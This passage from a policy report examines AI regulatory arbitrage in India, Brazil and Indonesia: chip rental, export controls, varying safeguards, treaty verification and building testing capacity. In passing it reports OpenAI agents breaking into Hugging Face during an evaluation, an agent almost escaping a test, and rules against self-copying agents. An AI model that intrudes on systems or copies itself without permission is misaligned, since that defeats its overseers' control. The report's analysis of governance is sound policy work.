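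This doesn't prove that anyone delayed the AI bill to please data-centre investors, since a tax break has fewer opponents than a law that also deals with copyright and bank chatbots. But legislators who have just spent R$5.2 billion to attract companies have a reason not to annoy them. Nachiappan finds a similar priority in Southeast Asia, where much of the policy debate puts investment and competitiveness ahead of the consequences of using AI.

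### Chinese companies and rented chips

Renting computing power abroad is easier than moving a company, because the customer can send its code and data over the internet to chips that are already there. To show that a company rented abroad to avoid a rule, one would need to know who rented the chips and whether the company could legally have bought them at home.

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, had arranged to use about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in a Jakarta data centre. Indosat, the Indonesian telecoms company that helped build Sahabat-AI, had bought the servers. INF Tech wanted to use the chips for finance and health work, and the arrangement appeared to be legal.

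We can roughly estimate what a cluster of that size could do by assuming that each chip can perform 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second and that training uses 40% of this capacity.

2,300 × 2.25 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 2.1 × 10^18 operations per second

10^25 ÷ (2.1 × 10^18) ≈ 4.8 million seconds, or about eight weeks

So the cluster could train a model to the EU's threshold for systemic risk in about two months. Reaching 10^26 operations, the threshold in California and South Korea, would take about a year and a half, which is too slow for a company trying to keep up with the frontier. There is no sign that INF Tech was training a model of either size.

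American chip policy drove this arrangement. A Chinese company that could buy the same chips freely at home would have much less reason to rent them in Jakarta. Indonesia's lack of an AI law probably made little difference to the choice, but it meant Indosat had no general duty to find out what its customer was training.

The American rules were also unclear. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created a worldwide licensing system for chips, but in May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. Quartz (2026) reports that this raised the question of whether Chinese AI companies could get advanced chips without licences through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. At the end of May 2026 BIS (2026), the American export-control agency, issued guidance that chips for companies headquartered in China need a licence wherever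 those companies operate. BIS said this requirement predated the Diffusion Rule, but it did not tell legitimate data-centre operators to shut down.

A new American rule, in effect since 19 November 2026, is meant to stop companies from getting around the chip restrictions through remote computing in third countries, according to BIS (2026). CNA's *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia* (2026) describes it as an attempt to close a loophole that Chinese firms had used. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen that happen before.

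Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule requires a licence from anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips knowing that they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, in other countries under an American arms embargo, or in Macau. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of a chip's speed. An Nvidia H100, a widely used older chip, scores about 16,000, so the limit is roughly 750 of them. A Blackwell chip scores about 36,000, so the limit is roughly 330. The Jakarta cluster's total would be about seven times the limit.

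The rule counts linked data centres together, and it still applies if an operator takes on a Chinese customer years after buying the chips. Data centres that already provide this much power to such companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also contains claims about whether earlier arrangements were legal, and Morrison Foerster calls those claims contestable. Some companies will presumably try to hide who the real customer is, so the rule's effectiveness will depend heavily on how carefully data centres check.

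The same rule introduced the licences for exporting advanced chips to Indonesia and Brazil. It also covers Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, because of the risk that the chips will end up in China. Companies headquartered in the United States are largely exempt, subject to reporting. Microsoft could therefore equip a data centre in São Paulo more easily than a Brazilian company could. This is a problem for Redata, which is meant to strengthen digital sovereignty, because its tax break on imported chips doesn't help companies that can't import them.

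India is not one of the five countries. Under the decision rule, some projects may go to India instead of Indonesia or Brazil, because the new licences make building more expensive in those two countries but not in India. Chip supply would be the cause of that shift. It is too early to see one, because companies take months to choose a site and the licensing rule is less than a month old.

The remote-access rule controls who gets computing power but doesn't require anyone to test the models they train with it. It could therefore let a licensed customer train a dangerous model, or block someone who only wanted to train a harmless one.

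### Products with fewer safeguards in some markets

Testers could check whether a company sells a less protected product in India by sending the same harmful requests from Delhi and Paris, in the same language and to the same version of the product. With 400 requests from each city, a difference in refusal rates of more than about seven percentage points would be unlikely to be due to chance. The test would be cheap and would need no help from the developer, but it would not reveal the company's motive for any difference.

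Grok is the clearest example of an AI product whose safeguards vary by country. In January 2026, when governments were condemning its sexual images of real people, X announced some limits for every user and others only for places where the images are illegal. The local limits depended on a country's laws on images, which a government could have without being able to test Grok, but people in countries without such laws still got less protection.

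The International Network's joint tests found weaker safeguards in some languages. This could be because developers have less text and probably do less testing in those languages, without any decision to treat a market worse. An Indian who writes in English may get the same protection as a Londoner. Weak oversight might let the problem last longer, since no Indian regulator is likely to measure it and demand a fix.

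A company can also supply less documentation where the rules require less. This is the easiest form of arbitrage because the company doesn't have to change the product. The EU requires developers to document general-purpose models, while India, Brazil and Indonesia have no comparable general requirement. Developers probably don't give these three governments everything they prepare for the EU, but nobody seems to have compared what the same developer gives to each government.

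### Testing and launching where oversight is thin

The best-known case of a company moving AI tests to escape a regulator is Uber's transfer of self-driving cars from one American state to another. In December 2016, California revoked the test cars' registrations because Uber had refused to get a testing permit. Uber sent the cars to Arizona, whose governor had welcomed them. In March 2018, one of them hit and killed a pedestrian in Tempe. The timing of the move and the reason for it are both clear, which makes this case unusually strong evidence of regulatory arbitrage.

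The Uber case is an imperfect guide to frontier models. Uber needed real roads for its tests and could move its cars by truck. A developer can test a model's hacking ability in its own laboratory, where the rules on internal testing are also weak. OpenAI did not need to go to a country with weak oversight to run the July 2026 evaluation in which its agents broke into Hugging Face. A developer would have more reason to go abroad for tests on people, such as a trial of an AI doctor, which would require real patients and permission to treat them. Developers could plausibly take such tests to India, Brazil or Indonesia, but this is a guess.

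Launches provide more evidence. In May 2023 Google opened its chatbot Bard in more than 180 countries and territories, including India, but not in the EU or Brazil. Ireland's data protection regulator said in June that Google had not yet given it enough information, and Bard launched in the EU and Brazil in July. In September 2024 Meta released its Llama 3.2 models under a licence that did not allow companies and individuals based in the EU to use the versions that can interpret images.

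These companies held products back from places with demanding regulators, so other countries got them first. The rules were mainly about personal data, and the delay elsewhere doesn't show that Google chose India as a testing ground. Bard's late arrival in Brazil suggests that demanding regulators can delay products in middle-income countries too.

Launch order has other explanations as well. India and Indonesia were the first countries to get ChatGPT Go, but both have many users who can't afford the full price, and that is enough to explain the choice without weak AI law. Stronger evidence that weak oversight attracts launches would be a series of risky features that companies launched first in countries with little oversight, even though demand was just as high elsewhere.

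### Whether EU duties spread

If EU rules change how developers build their models, people in Indonesia will get some protection without their government testing anything. Companies would also gain less from moving AI work to countries with weaker oversight. Schwab and colleagues summarise two opposing arguments about whether developers will make such changes.

Both start from the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. To comply with it, companies rebuilt the systems that store and process personal data and ask users for consent. After paying for that, they had no good reason to keep a second, weaker system for everyone else, so European rules spread beyond Europe, a pattern known as the Brussels effect.

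Christoph (2026) argues that AI compliance is easier to divide between markets. A developer can sell the same trained model everywhere and change only the risk assessments and disclosures, giving Europeans the full set and everyone else the minimum. Running two tiers costs little because the developer has already paid to build the model. Christoph allows an exception for frontier models because the EU may eventually require changes to the model itself, though it would have to specify them early enough for developers to build them in.

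Iradukunda (2025) argues that the exception already covers the cases that matter. The safety measures in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI apply to the model, not to the products built on it. On this view, developers that sign the code will use it as their global baseline, because making a different model for each market would be expensive.

The two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because a developer can vary some measures by country much more cheaply than others.

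| Measure | Cost of varying it by country | Likely reach of an EU duty |
|---|---|---|
| Removing dangerous material from the training data | High, since it would take two models | Worldwide |
| Training the model to refuse harmful requests | Fairly high | Mostly worldwide |
| Protecting the weights from thieves | High, since a thief needs only one copy | Worldwide |
| Filters on requests and answers | Low | Could stop at the EU's borders |
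| Risk assessments and disclosures | Very low | The EU, unless other governments ask |

The limits on Grok fit this pattern, since X could apply some of them country by country. Open-weight models are an exception, because users in any country can remove the safeguards.

A gap in Iradukunda's argument is that the code is voluntary. Meta refused to sign it in 2025, and xAI, the company behind Grok, signed only the chapter on safety and security. The AI Act still applies to both, but they can try to comply in other ways. Anton Leicht, whom Schwab and colleagues also discuss, doubts that the EU can enforce its rules against frontier developers at all, because implementation keeps being delayed and enforcement is politically fragile. If developers come to agree with him, they have less reason to change their models for anyone.

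It would also be hard to prove that EU rules caused a developer to adopt a safeguard worldwide. Developers have their own safety policies, fear lawsuits and must comply with California's law. If a model refuses the same request in Paris and Jakarta, the EU may have had nothing to do with it. It would be better evidence if a developer had resisted a safeguard, then added it everywhere soon after the EU first required it.

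On balance, Christoph seems right about paperwork and Iradukunda about safeguards built into the model. India, Brazil and Indonesia may gain more from pursuing the paperwork. The documents already exist, so a developer could send them to another government at almost no cost, but it will probably do so only if that government asks. The safeguards may reach these countries without any effort on their part, but European rules are unlikely to make a developer test them thoroughly in Indonesian.

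### How strong the evidence is

| Form of arbitrage | Evidence | What seems to drive it |
|---|---|---|
| Renting computing power abroad | Documented, including in Indonesia | American limits on chip supply |
| Selling a less protected product | Documented for Grok's image limits; plausible for other safeguards | Local laws on content |
| Supplying less documentation | Plausible, because legal duties differ | AI law, including the EU's |
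| Launching later where regulators are demanding | Documented for Bard | Mainly data protection law |
| Testing where oversight is thin | Documented for Uber's cars; no known case for frontier models in the three countries | Permit rules for test cars |
| Moving training to escape safety rules | No known case in the three countries | Tax, power, chips and customers explain the investment better |

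The lack of evidence that AI work moves to countries with weak oversight is more reassuring for some kinds of work than for others. Anyone can see when a chatbot launches, and a large data centre is hard to hide. But only the operator and its customer may know what is being trained in a data centre, and India, Brazil and Indonesia impose no general duty to report large training runs. If a developer did move a dangerous project to one of them, the government might not find out.

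## Effects on international safety agreements

If several governments agreed to ban training runs above a certain size, and a developer then carried one out in a Jakarta data centre without Indonesia's government noticing, the agreement would have failed for every member. Whether weak capacity in India, Brazil and Indonesia would do this much harm depends on what an agreement requires of its members. No international agreement yet limits the abilities of frontier models, so the evidence has to come from the bodies these countries have joined and the laws that governments have already written.

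### What the three countries have joined

| Body or text | India | Brazil | Indonesia |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Network | Not a member | Not a member | Not a member |
| New Delhi summit declaration | Endorsed, as host | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| United Nations scientific panel | One expert | One expert | No expert |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Not named among the signatories | Signed | Signed |
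| BRICS | Member | Member | Member |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | No part in the negotiations | No part in the negotiations | No part in the negotiations |

All three governments have endorsed international statements on AI, but none belongs to the International Network, whose members test models together. The Network still had ten members when it met in Seoul in July 2026, according to the UK AI Security Institute, and its next guidance will focus particularly on AI agents. India, Brazil and Indonesia will not help write that guidance, though Kenya, which is a member, will.

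The broadest text is the declaration of the AI Impact Summit, which India hosted in February 2026. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 90 countries that endorsed it, including the United States and China, along with the European Union and a United Nations agricultural fund. The declaration refers to a charter on access to AI, a shared collection of tools and benchmarks called the Trusted AI Commons, and several sets of principles, nearly all of them explicitly voluntary. On security, it mentions "industry-led voluntary measures". It sets no limits on models, and Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) noted that the declaration contained no concrete commitments.

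The Commons could still save a new testing team in Brasília some work. The Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments that works through the OECD, plans to contribute to the Commons, according to the OECD's *GPAI Council Meeting in New Delhi, India* (2026). The partnership is also writing a policy toolkit with countries outside its membership.

The United Nations scientific panel reviews evidence and does not negotiate. Its experts serve as individuals, so the Brazilian expert doesn't speak for Brazil. Governments met at the United Nations' Global Dialogue in July 2026. There the United States argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, and China presented its cheap open models as a public good that could narrow inequality, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). It is unclear what India, Brazil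 and Indonesia argued.

Their position in BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes China and Russia, is clearer. BRICS welcomed Indonesia as a member in July 2025 (BRICS, 2025). In a separate statement on AI, BRICS leaders called for governance centred on the United Nations and for help with building capacity in developing countries. They warned that a growing number of competing initiatives could widen a "legitimacy gap". When India hosted the group in September 2026, the leaders again stressed AI's economic opportunities, according to Zhang's *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi* (2026). In the full text of their declaration, published in El Ciudadano's *BRICS New Delhi Declaration 2026 (Full version english)* (2026), they ask for more representation of developing countries in global decisions. But a government can support all of these positions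 and still refuse to let foreign inspectors into a data centre.

In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed. The founders include Indonesia (Xinhua, 2026) and Brazil (AsiaOne, 2026). At least seven more countries, including Vietnam and Tanzania, signed on 31 July (Fudan University, 2026), and by November China's foreign ministry counted 38 founding members (Mchunu, 2026). India is probably not a member, since press accounts don't name it, but confirming this would require a full list of members.

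The new organisation aims to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair", and China wants it to focus on practical cooperation and building capacity in poorer countries. It could therefore help Indonesia train testers. There is no sign yet that it will inspect data centres or limit what developers build. It also isn't fully operating. China became the first country to ratify the agreement only in November, according to Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026).

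The only binding international treaty on AI is the Council of Europe's 2024 convention. Five Latin American countries helped negotiate it, but Brazil did not, nor did any country from South or Southeast Asia. Schwab and colleagues point out that the convention covers AI systems in general and doesn't mention loss of control or help with weapons of mass destruction. Joining it would give India no new duties concerning frontier models.

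### Which work every member would have to do

Governments can endorse a voluntary declaration without hiring anyone, but an agreement with real limits would require them to agree on those limits, detect breaches, report incidents, recognise each other's tests and respond when something goes wrong. The World Internet Conference suggests dividing such work according to who controls the models, has the information and can respond. Under that division, only part of the work would have to be done in every country.

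| Task | What every member needs | What only some countries need |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing on limits | Officials who understand the proposal, and a national law to apply it | Experts who can turn a danger into a measurable limit |
| Detecting breaches | Records of large data centres and a right of entry for inspectors | Inspectors at training sites; chip tracking that starts where factories make the chips |
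| Reporting incidents | A reporting channel and people who can investigate | A duty on developers to report what their own tests find |
| Recognising tests | A few people who can judge a technical report | Full testing teams with deep access to models |
| Responding | Power to warn, repair and block | Power to make a developer change a model or stop a training run |

A country doesn't need its own laboratory to negotiate limits on AI. If the proposal is to ban models that can shut down a power grid unaided, an Indonesian delegate should be able to ask how anyone would measure that ability, and a university could advise the delegate. Once members agree on a limit, each must put it into its own law, because a treaty between governments doesn't usually bind companies directly.

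How to detect a breach depends on the type of limit. Inspectors could check a limit on computing power at large data centres. Governments could also track the most advanced chips from the factory, because few companies make them. Schwab and colleagues cite research on ways to verify how much computing power a training run used without exposing the model's weights. India, Brazil and Indonesia make none of the most advanced chips, but all three want large data centres, so inspectors could need to visit each country.

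A limit on a model's abilities, such as hacking, requires tests of the model itself. One good team can run these tests for many countries, because a model that can break into a server in London can do the same in São Paulo. The exceptions are dangers that depend on language or local systems, such as fraud in Portuguese.

Incident reporting is different because harm can appear anywhere. Suppose a fault in one model makes hospital software recommend the wrong doses, and doctors notice it three times in India, twice in Brazil and twice in Indonesia. Each government sees only two or three cases, which it could easily blame on the hospitals. Somebody who saw all seven reports, and knew that the software in every case used the same model, would have a good reason to contact the developer.

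Schwab and colleagues studied twenty jurisdictions and found none with a body responsible for combining reports from different models and countries. Ten of the twenty have no reporting duty of their own. An effective duty needs a recipient, a triggering event, a deadline and a consequence for failing to report. Of the 27 provisions on reporting, only three state both a deadline and a consequence. Two are in EU law, and the third is a Brazilian rule that gives courts 72 hours to report problems with their own AI. India has five reporting provisions, as many as the EU, but none applies to the companies that build models.

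No binding rule in the sample requires anyone to report a near miss, such as an agent almost escaping from a test. This is a serious gap for an international agreement, because a near miss in California might be Brazil's only warning before an attack.

To recognise another country's tests, a government needs a few people who can read the results critically and notice, for example, if the testers used an old version of the model or wrote every prompt in English. Governments also have to agree on what counts as failure. Few national rules define it, so Brazil could accept a British test and still not know whether the model had passed. The World Internet Conference wants countries to coordinate their evaluations so that the results are comparable, and to check whether developers keep their safety commitments over time. The group is largely Chinese, so its proposal suggests some common ground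 with the West, although it doesn't represent any government's position.

Every member must also be able to respond to harm on its own territory by warning banks, installing fixes or blocking a service. Indonesia has shown that it can block a service quickly. However, only American authorities can legally stop a training run in California.

Countries can make some use of foreign regulators' powers. Schwab and colleagues describe a proposal by Iradukunda under which a country would record serious incidents using the EU's categories of harm and share the records with the European AI Office. The Office can demand information from a developer, run its own tests and order the developer to withdraw a model from the European market. Brazil could therefore provide evidence for an order it has no power to issue. However, the Office has too few staff for its existing work, and the better-funded partner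 tends to choose the agenda and methods.

### An example with three training sites

Suppose an agreement bans training runs above a certain size, and three countries have data centres large enough to break the ban. National inspectors would detect a secret run with a probability of 0.9 in country A, 0.9 in country B and 0.3 in country C. A developer that wants to cheat will choose country C, where it has a 70% chance of avoiding detection. The average detection probability across the three countries, 0.7, therefore overstates the chance of catching it.

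Now suppose the members also track advanced chips, and that this check alone would detect the run with a probability of 0.7. The developer escapes only if both checks miss it. If the two checks are independent, the probability of detection in country C is

1 − (1 − 0.3) × (1 − 0.7) = 1 − 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.79

With chip tracking, the probability of detecting cheating in countries A and B rises to 0.97. Country C is still the best place to cheat, but cheating there is much more likely to be detected than before, even though its own inspectors haven't improved. If their probability of detecting cheating rose from 0.3 to 0.6, the overall probability in country C would be 0.60 without chip tracking and 0.88 with it.

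Whether 0.79 is high enough depends on what the developer could gain and lose. Suppose the secret run is worth 100 to the developer, which loses 200 if caught.

| Situation | Expected penalty | Expected gain from cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Country A, inspectors only | 0.9 × 200 = 180 | 100 − 180 = −80 |
| Country C, inspectors only | 0.3 × 200 = 60 | 100 − 60 = 40 |
| Country C, inspectors and chip tracking | 0.79 × 200 = 158 | 100 − 158 = −58 |

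With these figures, any probability above 0.5 deters the developer, so chip tracking turns a profitable breach into a bad bet.

The numbers are invented, and the result assumes that the developer knows which country is weakest and can move there for free. If moving cost 50, cheating in country C would no longer be profitable even without chip tracking, because 40 − 50 = −10. The example also assumes that members impose the penalty. Better detection would change little if the violator were a powerful company that nobody dared to punish.

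Independence is the most doubtful assumption. If the national inspectors and the chip trackers both rely on the data centre's own records, one set of false records could fool them both. In the worst case, the inspectors catch only runs that chip tracking would have caught, and the probability of detection in country C is 0.70 instead of 0.79. That would still deter the developer in this example.

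Chip tracking also produces false alarms. If it wrongly flags 5% of 40 compliant data centres each year, somebody has to investigate two false alarms a year. An international team could do this in country C, but only if the government lets the team in and can identify who runs each building. So even an agreement based mainly on chip tracking would need some help from country C.

The method works only for limits on size. It would miss a small project that retrained an open-weight model to make it better at hacking, because the project might need only a few dozen chips.

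The American licensing rule of November 2026 is a partial version of such a check, but it largely exempts American companies. A safety agreement would have to cover them too, or a developer could break the limit in an American company's data centre.

### Red lines and existing prohibitions

In September 2025 a campaign called the Global Call for AI Red Lines asked governments to reach an international agreement on verifiable prohibitions by the end of 2026. Red lines are AI uses or behaviours that should never be allowed. With 2026 almost over, governments have not reached such an agreement.

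Schwab and colleagues tested whether negotiators could build an international agreement from laws that countries already have, and concluded that they largely couldn't. One of the researchers works at The Future Society, which co-leads the campaign, so the group had no obvious reason to want this answer. Of the 127 prohibitions in their sample, 90 forbid a use of AI, such as making sexual images of children, 24 forbid an ability, and 13 forbid a harmful result. The campaign concentrates on abilities because testers can look for them before a model's release, while the police can punish a harmful use only after someone attempts it.

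The prohibitions in the sample have the largest gaps in the most dangerous areas. Only one concerns chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none concerns offensive hacking. Most of the others deal with manipulation, children's safety and human rights, where legislators only had to extend existing bans to AI.

Even when several governments worry about the same danger, their rules differ a good deal. The sample contains four approaches to loss of control.

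| Where | What the rule asks for |
|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | AI must not hurt or deceive people on its own initiative |
| New South Wales, Australia | Limits on self-copying, and switches that stop a system immediately |
| India | A person approves critical actions by autonomous systems |
| European Union's code of practice | The developer doesn't proceed when the risk is unacceptable |

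An agent that copies itself to a second server without permission, but hurts and deceives nobody, has crossed the line in New South Wales but may not have in the United Arab Emirates. In India, it depends on whether copying itself was a "critical" action. Under the European code, the question is whether the developer should have gone ahead at all.

None of the 127 prohibitions defines the level of AI capability at which it takes effect. More than half don't specify who would detect a breach. The problem is worse among the strictest bans, as 27 of the 39 absolute prohibitions include no means of detection. A government could agree to a red line against dangerous hacking, but nobody could check compliance until experts had decided which hacking tasks a model must be unable to complete.

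A red-lines agreement may still be possible, because a treaty can come before the national laws. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, requires each member to pass a law that applies its prohibitions. The study also leaves out defence and national security, where some of the missing bans may exist, and it doesn't cover the United States, China or Indonesia. Different wording is weak evidence that governments disagree about the danger. The missing thresholds seem a more serious problem, because setting them requires technical work that few governments can do.

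The three countries would also start from different legal positions. Twelve of Brazil's fourteen prohibitions use firm language such as "shall not", although they concern courts, elections and crime. Brazil's Congress must also approve treaties, and the long delay to the country's AI bill suggests that approval might be slow. India's prohibitions mostly use "should", so India would have to turn advice into law. Indonesia would need a statute for any criminal penalty.

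### Whether countries without frontier developers can influence them

Anton Leicht, whose argument Schwab and colleagues summarise, thinks rules in countries without frontier developers can't constrain frontier development. He argues that no international instrument can bind an American government that treats control over its own AI industry as a strategic necessity. He advises countries without frontier developers to govern how people use AI instead.

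The record so far mostly supports him. When the American government cut off foreign access to Anthropic's newest models in June 2026, India could only negotiate. Indonesia won commitments from X over Grok, and Brazil made Meta change how it used Brazilians' data. But both governments changed only how a company treated their own citizens, not which abilities a developer builds into its next model.

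Leicht's argument is weaker when the training happens inside the country. Brazil could require companies that take its data-centre tax break to keep a record of large training runs, and India could do the same with its tax holiday. Neither country would need Washington's permission. If the condition were expensive, companies might build elsewhere, but listing the largest customers and how many chips each one used would cost very little compared with a $15 billion data centre. Inspectors in the example would need these lists first.

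Schwab and colleagues argue that countries can close their domestic gaps before any international agreement exists. They can require a regulator to respond to an evaluation body's findings, and they can assign somebody to monitor compliance with an existing prohibition. The Dubai International Financial Centre did the latter in 2026, when it added a certification scheme to prohibitions from 2023. This advice suits work that every member of an agreement would have to do anyway. For example, a single address for incident reports in Brazil would be useful with or without a treaty.

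However, when countries act alone, companies build separate systems to comply with each country's rules, and these are expensive to combine later. If India asks for reports within six hours and Brazil within 72 hours, a developer can use the shorter deadline for both, but if the two countries define an incident differently, nobody can add up their figures. Countries could avoid much of this by using a common form from the start. The OECD has already proposed one with 29 criteria, which may be too many for a hospital that has to report quickly.

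Closing domestic gaps also can't solve the problem in country C if its government doesn't want it solved. Some governments may value a secret training run on their territory more than the agreement it breaks. In that case, Leicht's doubts about national power fully apply, and outside checks such as chip tracking matter more.

Schwab and colleagues describe a different view, held by Wilkinson and colleagues at Chatham House, a British research institute. The Chatham House group argues that private firms have the data on what models can do, that rivalry between great powers rules out binding commitments, and that international institutions lack the power to enforce anything. It expects serious coordination to become possible only after a cross-border AI crisis, and only where there are institutions to build on.

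Events in 2026 fit the first half of this claim fairly well. The Grok scandal led Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines to act within days of each other, but each government made its own decision. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and five months later there is still no binding agreement. Wilkinson and colleagues could fairly reply that neither event was a crisis on the scale they have in mind. But their claim is hard to test if they can call any event that doesn't lead to coordination too small.

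The second half of the argument, that governments should prepare before a crisis, is more useful. If a crisis opens a brief opportunity, governments will have to use whatever already exists. For example, Brazil's data protection regulator should know whom to call in New Delhi and Jakarta before criminals use the same model against banks in all three countries.

Okolo and Raji are more concerned with who writes the rules. They want poorer countries to help create agreements from the start, and object to inviting them only to the sidelines of a meeting or asking them to sign a finished text. This matters partly because excluded countries can turn to other organizations. Analysts cited by The Next Web describe the World AI Cooperation Organization as a body for developing countries outside Western frameworks, and it went from no members to 38 in four months. India has never joined the Nuclear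 Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it considers discriminatory because the treaty accepts the nuclear weapons of five countries but bars all other members from having them. India would probably view an AI agreement the same way if it let American and Chinese companies train models of any size but forbade India to do so.

Okolo and Raji also give an example of inclusion that seems to have helped. UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural and scientific agency, has 194 member states, and Latin American and Caribbean governments later based their own declaration on its AI principles. But those principles aren't binding, so adopting them required little of governments. Even the United States and China endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which committed them to nothing. Wide participation makes an agreement more legitimate, but it can also limit the text to what 90 governments will accept.

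These views conflict less when applied to particular tasks. Leicht is probably right that Brazil can't set the limits for a laboratory in California, but it can organise its own reporting and response, as Schwab and colleagues argue. Okolo and Raji's point matters most for detection, because an agreement needs the consent of every country with a large data centre, and a country that had no part in writing the rules has less reason to let inspectors in.

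### If membership required a testing institute

One response to weak capacity would be to admit only countries that can test frontier models. This would protect secrets and keep discussions technical, but it would exclude India, Brazil and Indonesia for now and could make the agreement easier to violate. In the earlier example, suppose country C stays outside, refuses chip tracking and has no duty to look for secret runs, so the chance of detection there falls to 0.1. The expected gain from cheating then rises from 40 to 100 − 0.1 × 200 = 80.

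The International Network has not applied such a strict test. Kenya is a member, although Schwab and colleagues found no Kenyan body whose job includes evaluating AI. India has such a body on paper but is not a member. The study may have missed a Kenyan team that no law or strategy mentions. Even so, a shortage of testers doesn't seem to be the main reason India is not in the Network.

If every country were admitted on the same terms, a government might use its membership to reassure investors while doing no inspections, or leak a description of a dangerous ability that another member had shared in confidence. Giving members different duties would deal with much of this. Every country could report incidents, keep records of large data centres and let inspectors in, but only those with secure testing teams would handle a model's weights or see the most dangerous results.

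The International Atomic Energy Agency lets countries with very little nuclear material follow simpler inspection rules. In 2005 its board tightened those rules because they prevented inspectors from checking whether a country still qualified. An AI agreement with lighter duties for countries that have few chips would also need to let inspectors check whether those countries still qualify, since a company can fill an empty building with chips within months.

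None of the three countries would qualify for light treatment for long. India's public programme alone has about 38,000 chips, and a single cluster in Jakarta has about 2,300. Brazil at least has experience of accepting inspectors from a neighbour. Since the early 1990s, Brazil and Argentina have inspected each other's nuclear sites through a joint agency.

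## Ways to build capacity, and what each would cost

A government's first ten testers could look for dangerous abilities in frontier models, or they could check the AI systems that already help officials decide which children need a social worker and which patients need a doctor. Ten people can't do both jobs thoroughly, so the government has to choose, although many of the skills are the same.

### What to test first

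Galdon Clavell and Magaard, who write for Eticas, a group that audits AI systems, argue in *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (2026) that poorer countries should start with the systems already in use. They found fewer than twenty independent audits and assessments of such systems published in ten years across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia, although Latin America's public sector alone has at least 234 documented algorithms. They expect AI safety institutes to leave this gap open because the institutes study what frontier models can do in areas such as biology and hacking.

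In 2019 and 2020, Eticas audited a model that scores 3.9 million children in an unnamed Latin American country on their risk of being separated from their families by the state. The audit revealed weaknesses that were not apparent from the model's reported score of 0.94 on a standard measure of how well it ranks children, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Only about 3 in 1,000 children are separated, so most of that score came from correctly ranking children who were never likely to be. At its alert threshold, the model flagged 73% of the children who were separated.

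Suppose these rates hold for all 3.9 million children and the system flags the 5% with the highest scores.

Children separated: 3,900,000 × 0.003 = 11,700

Children caught: 11,700 × 0.73 ≈ 8,500

Children flagged: 3,900,000 × 0.05 = 195,000

The system would miss about 3,200 children, and only about one in 23 flagged children would be among those separated. A caseworker who hears "0.94" would not guess either figure. The auditors also found that the model scored 16- and 17-year-olds although its training data included no children of those ages, and that scores rose as parents' education and local incomes fell. The institutions that commissioned the audit never published it, so outsiders don't know whether they fixed the problems.

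Eticas also audited Robot Laura, a Brazilian system that predicts whether hospital patients will deteriorate. The system had processed 8.6 million patient visits by 2021. In 2,874 records from one hospital, its warnings about patients aged 18 to 39 were right 68% of the time for men and 39% for women. It also missed deterioration disproportionately often in women of that age. A hospital that learns this can warn its nurses and ask the developer to recalibrate the system.

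These audits are good evidence that testing deployed systems finds important faults. But Eticas has an arm that sells audits, and much of the evidence comes from its own work, including reports that nobody else can check. The criticism of safety institutes is also overstated. Singapore's institute publishes guidance on testing finished products, the International Network has tested how agents handle fraud in nine languages, and India's programme has funded bias audits and deepfake detection.

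Severe risks reach poorer countries too. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) argues that the risks from frontier models are universal, although the harm won't be spread evenly. It gives the example of a self-described youth organisation that used ChatGPT accounts to write comments meant to influence Ghana's presidential election. OpenAI banned the accounts. The case was fairly mild, but it shows how easily an American model can affect another country's politics.

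Galdon Clavell and Magaard want testers to evaluate a system's effects on people instead of the model's abilities. This works for a welfare score, because auditors can compare its predictions with thousands of results. But it doesn't work for a model that might be able to shut down a payment system, because testers would have no results to study until somebody used it to do so, which is too late to prevent the harm.

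A better argument for starting with deployed systems is that the government can act on what it finds. A ministry can suspend its own welfare software, whereas it can't retrain a foreign company's model. Testing a frontier model is still worthwhile if the result would change a local decision, such as how quickly banks must install security updates. The best first target for a new team is probably a public service or bank product built on a foreign general-purpose model. The team can test the product for ordinary errors, then run some of the same tasks on the underlying model.

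### Staff and tools that serve both aims

Between 2022 and 2026, Eticas and the German development agency GIZ assessed thirteen AI systems in Africa and the Asia-Pacific. One advises farmers in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar. Its developers had carefully checked its answers against a set of questions, but they had no plan for AI incidents and no structured defence against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that the model reads. Learning to find these gaps in a farming chatbot gives an engineer some of the skills needed to test a frontier agent.

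Tests of frontier risks and of deployed systems both benefit from statisticians who can recognize when a score of 0.94 means less than it seems to, native speakers who can write realistic tasks, and a secure system for recording what a model did. Specialists in biological weapons and engineers who retrain models to bring out hidden abilities mainly help with frontier risks. Social workers and hospital records mainly help with deployed systems, so a testing team should borrow these from the ministry concerned instead of acquiring its own.

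Test data seems to be the best thing to buy first. According to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), a November brief from the United Nations scientific panel found that data is the most reusable part of AI capacity but attracts the least investment. A summary of that brief, UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, adds that people can get past safeguards more easily in some languages with little digital text, and that test sets made with native speakers would let countries measure such gaps. For example, a team in Jakarta could use the same 400 private fraud conversations in Indonesian to test a bank's chatbot in March and a new open-weight model in April.

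### Six ways to organise the work

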